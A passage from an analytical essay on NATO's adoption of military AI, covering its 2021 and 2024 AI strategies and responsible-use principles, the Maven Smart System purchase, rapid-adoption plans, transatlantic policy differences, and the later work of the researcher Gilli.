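The paper recommends a "3S" strategy, which Lanata equates with his command's motto: start small, think big and scale up. NATO would begin with modest projects, plan from the outset for wider use, and extend the ones that succeed. It also recommends that NATO protect and nurture its innovators. Lanata writes that his command had set up an Innovation Branch for this purpose.

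In February 2019 Gilli urged NATO to prepare early but said less about how to do it. The 2020 paper supplies a method. It suits his view that immature software fails because of small mistakes, since a small project that fails does little damage. The last step is the hardest. A program that searches documents may work well in one headquarters, but extending it to thirty countries takes shared data, compatible security rules and trained staff. Gilli had expected the need for these complements to slow AI down. Lanata largely agrees, and thinks that changing the organisation, its culture and its procedures matters more than the technology.

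Lanata also wants well-designed interfaces, clear decision processes and "informed trust to the machine (not blind faith!)". He tells political leaders that ethical reflection is essential but must not slow research, and he expects to identify the ethical issues as the work progresses. This approach is reasonable for a tool that searches documents, but with targeting software, people may die before anyone identifies the problem.

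### The AI strategies of 2021 and 2024

In December 2019, the month the volume appeared, NATO leaders agreed a roadmap for seven technologies, including data, AI and autonomy, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology*. NATO (2021) announced that defence ministers had agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021.

The strategy has four aims. NATO and its members should set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster and in ways that let their forces work together, protect their own AI technology, and guard against malicious use by others. They also committed themselves to six principles, which apply to every type of AI application:

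- Lawfulness means compliance with national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.
- Explainability and traceability require applications that people can appropriately understand and review.
- Reliability requires well-defined uses, with testing for safety and security throughout a system's life.
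- Governability requires appropriate human-machine interaction, the ability to detect unintended consequences, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation requires steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

These principles do not require a person to approve each attack, so a member could field an autonomous weapon and still claim to respect them. NATO also leaves much of the definition of "appropriate" to its members by treating the principles as a baseline that does not override national commitments. Members may therefore differ on whether twenty seconds is an appropriate time to review a target.

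Being able to switch a system off is most useful when its failures are easy to see. An operator can deactivate a drone that flies the wrong way. But if a decision support system recommends the wrong house as a target, the screen looks much as it would for the right one, so the operator has no obvious reason to intervene.

NATO promised to assess risks before deploying AI and to have test centres develop good practice. In October 2022 it created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which NATO (2022) describes as a forum for members and the focal point for putting the principles into practice. The board's members come from governments, universities, companies and civil society. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board started work on a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could define "appropriate" in terms that an inspector can check. NATO's timeline,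 updated in November 2026, records the start of this work but not its completion.

In July 2024, after ChatGPT had made generative AI famous, NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that NATO initially released only a summary with few details. In that summary, NATO calls it vital to use generative AI and similar technologies as soon as possible where they apply. The six principles remain in force.

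The revision comes closer to the volume's subject by listing "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that merit NATO's attention. However, none of its nine intended outcomes deals with that issue directly; the nearest are a workforce ready for AI and an alliance-wide network for testing. Members are to commit to measurable steps through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which the alliance agrees what forces each country should provide. NATO also expects it may need retraining programmes, changes in job roles and more technical experts in military operations.

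The testing network may be the most useful part. NATO wants facilities that can test AI under varied technological, procedural and operational conditions. These facilities could test real officers working with the AI under a realistic workload, with limited time for each decision. Researchers could then measure how often the officers correct the machine's errors and how often they override its correct answers. The summary doesn't commit NATO to measuring either, and tests of the software alone couldn't measure them.

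### How much influence the volume had

Gilli says that the December 2018 workshop took place some months before NATO headquarters began work on the AI strategy, and that it attracted interest from headquarters, Allied Command Transformation, the European Commission and the Italian air force. Some influence is therefore plausible. But if that timing is right, work on the strategy had probably started before the volume appeared in December 2019, so the volume could have affected the strategy's content but hardly the decision to write it.

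The public summaries of the two strategies cite no research papers, so they can't settle the question. NATO says it developed the six principles from its members' approaches and from work in international forums. One likely model is the five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, because all five have close counterparts in NATO's list. The phrase "human-machine interaction" under governability is no evidence of influence either, because the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had already adopted a guiding principle on that subject in November 2019.

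Gilli did have opportunities to pass on his ideas in person. He was a consultant on NATO 2030, the Secretary General's reform initiative, from May to November 2020, and in 2021 he was a mentor in a headquarters programme on AI education. The NATO 2030 agenda included two bodies that now support AI companies: the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which runs competitions for start-ups and has a network of test centres, and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. But many people advised on NATO 2030, and Gilli's advice is distinct from any influence of the book he edited.

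There is better evidence that the 2020 paper had influence. Lanata, who praises only this later paper, writes that many of its proposals closely match his command's efforts, including its contribution to the AI strategy. He doesn't say that the command took the proposals from the paper, and he describes steps the command had taken towards innovation over the previous two years. He says the study "comes in handy" in making the case for continuing this work. The College's research seems to have had a modest influence by helping officials argue for what they already wanted.

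### The Maven Smart System

On 25 March 2025 NATO bought the kind of machine that the volume's title suggests, a NATO version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which announced the purchase in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), bought it for Allied Command Operations, which commands the alliance's operations. The system combines intelligence, supports targeting and planning, and is meant to speed up decisions. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and other kinds of machine learning.

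The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, and NCIA calls it one of the fastest in NATO's history. It seems to be only weak evidence against Gilli's view that military AI spreads slowly, because NATO was buying a product that others had spent years developing. American commands around the world already used it heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). NATO did not disclose the price.

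Learning to use the system has taken longer. In August, five months after the purchase, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025) in Stavanger, Norway, trained selected staff on Maven so that it could use the software in the NATO exercises it directs. Janes quotes Vice Admiral Morley saying that the system was installed at two NATO headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands, but that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". Morley wanted AI to improve decisions under clear constraints, and urged care about how data goes in and out. The delay fits the brothers' theory well, since they had always treated acquiring a technology and adopting it as separate problems.

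NCIA promises that Maven will be used safely and securely but gives no rule for how staff must check the targets it recommends. The six principles require that a person remain responsible and that NATO be able to disengage the system. Beyond that, how staff check a target depends largely on local orders and on how much time the commander allows. Exercises would be a good way to learn how much time officers need.

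### Faster adoption and American policy

NATO's leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague in June 2025. The plan is meant to bring new technological products into members' armed forces within 24 months. Governments are to speed up procurement, commit money and accept more risk, while NATO supports them with common standards of approval. Two years is a short time to change how an army trains its officers, though it may be enough to install software.

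*The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026 went further, committing NATO to a shared "warfighting cloud" and to "adopting powerful AI models". The declaration is short and does not mention responsible use, although the principles of 2021 still stand and NATO had issued no new AI strategy by the end of November. At the summit, leaders also launched a programme that will spend more than $40 billion over five years on defences against drones and aims to have five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. The target for operators supports Gilli's argument about complements, because NATO's response to cheaper machines includes many more people to operate them.

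NCIA head Dylan Browne has since announced plans for €2.7 billion of business over two years in AI, cybersecurity, cloud computing and related fields, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption*. OpenAI said NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month (words or fragments of words) in cybersecurity work with the company, EconoTimes also reports.

Staff officers may first notice NATO's adoption of AI in their paperwork. NATO Allied Command Transformation is developing an assistant called AIDA, and envisages that each officer could eventually have a team of AI agents to do research, write briefings and coordinate comments. A second tool, CLAIRE, searches documents by meaning instead of by matching words. Neither tool selects targets, but if an agent leaves something out of a briefing, a commander who reads only that briefing won't know.

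Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Familiar mistakes can be just as dangerous as new ones if officers have more chances to make them and less time to notice them. If Kunertova is right, the fear of escalation that Gilli played down in 2019 deserves more weight now that NATO has AI software in its headquarters.

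The members may also disagree about limits on AI. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, argues that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. According to the brief, the administration puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans care more about safety, transparency and accountability. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would continue to follow the agreed principles.

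The US government has firmly resisted outside limits on how it uses AI. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

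ICDS concludes that European members must be able to use military AI without the United States, and that they especially need their own advanced models. This independence would protect them if Washington withdrew a system or changed its terms of use, but it would be expensive. Separate European and American systems could also make it harder for the allies' forces to operate together, a danger Dufour described in 2018. Strict common data standards would reduce that danger, but only if both sides followed them.

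### Gilli's work since 2020

Gilli's research has moved away from the volume's subject. The University of St Andrews lists his publications on submarines in warming oceans, guerrilla firepower, and the effect of technological change on who serves in the US military. He now has a part in the adoption of AI that he wrote about, as he advises the office of Italy's Undersecretary of State for Defence and has been an expert mentor for DIANA.

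Of his recent publications, the one closest to NATO's AI plans is about multi-domain operations, which coordinate action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Directing all five at once requires combining far more information than a staff can read, which is one reason commanders want systems such as Maven. In *NATO, multi-domain operations and the future of the Atlantic alliance*, Gilli, Gilli and Grgic (2025) use the history of such operations to identify three areas that matter for success. They also warn that the approach could cause problems for individual members, the alliance system and its competitive strategy. They discuss growing risks from the technologies that make these operations possible, and call for comprehensive planning. The tone is less reassuring than in 2019, when Gilli told NATO not to worry about an AI arms race, but he still calls for early preparation.

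In his April 2025 slides, *Future Warfare*, Gilli (2025) compares the war in Ukraine with the two American-led wars against Iraq. He lists ubiquitous drones, commercial communications in space and "algorithmic-based precision" among the features of the war in Ukraine. He notes that a single Global Hawk drone in 2003 used five times the satellite communications of the 1991 war, which again shows how much support one machine can require. He also puts the share of precision-guided weapons at 10 percent in 1991 and 100 percent in 2003. The 2003 figure is much too high, since about a third of the munitions that coalition aircraft dropped that year were unguided.

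Gilli concludes that "War is not changing, it's just being waged". This continues the 2019 brief's argument that automation in war is old, although the slides acknowledge that drones are now everywhere. His claim about war itself is still defensible, but an officer who has to judge a list of targets from Maven is doing a job that hardly existed when Gilli joined the College.
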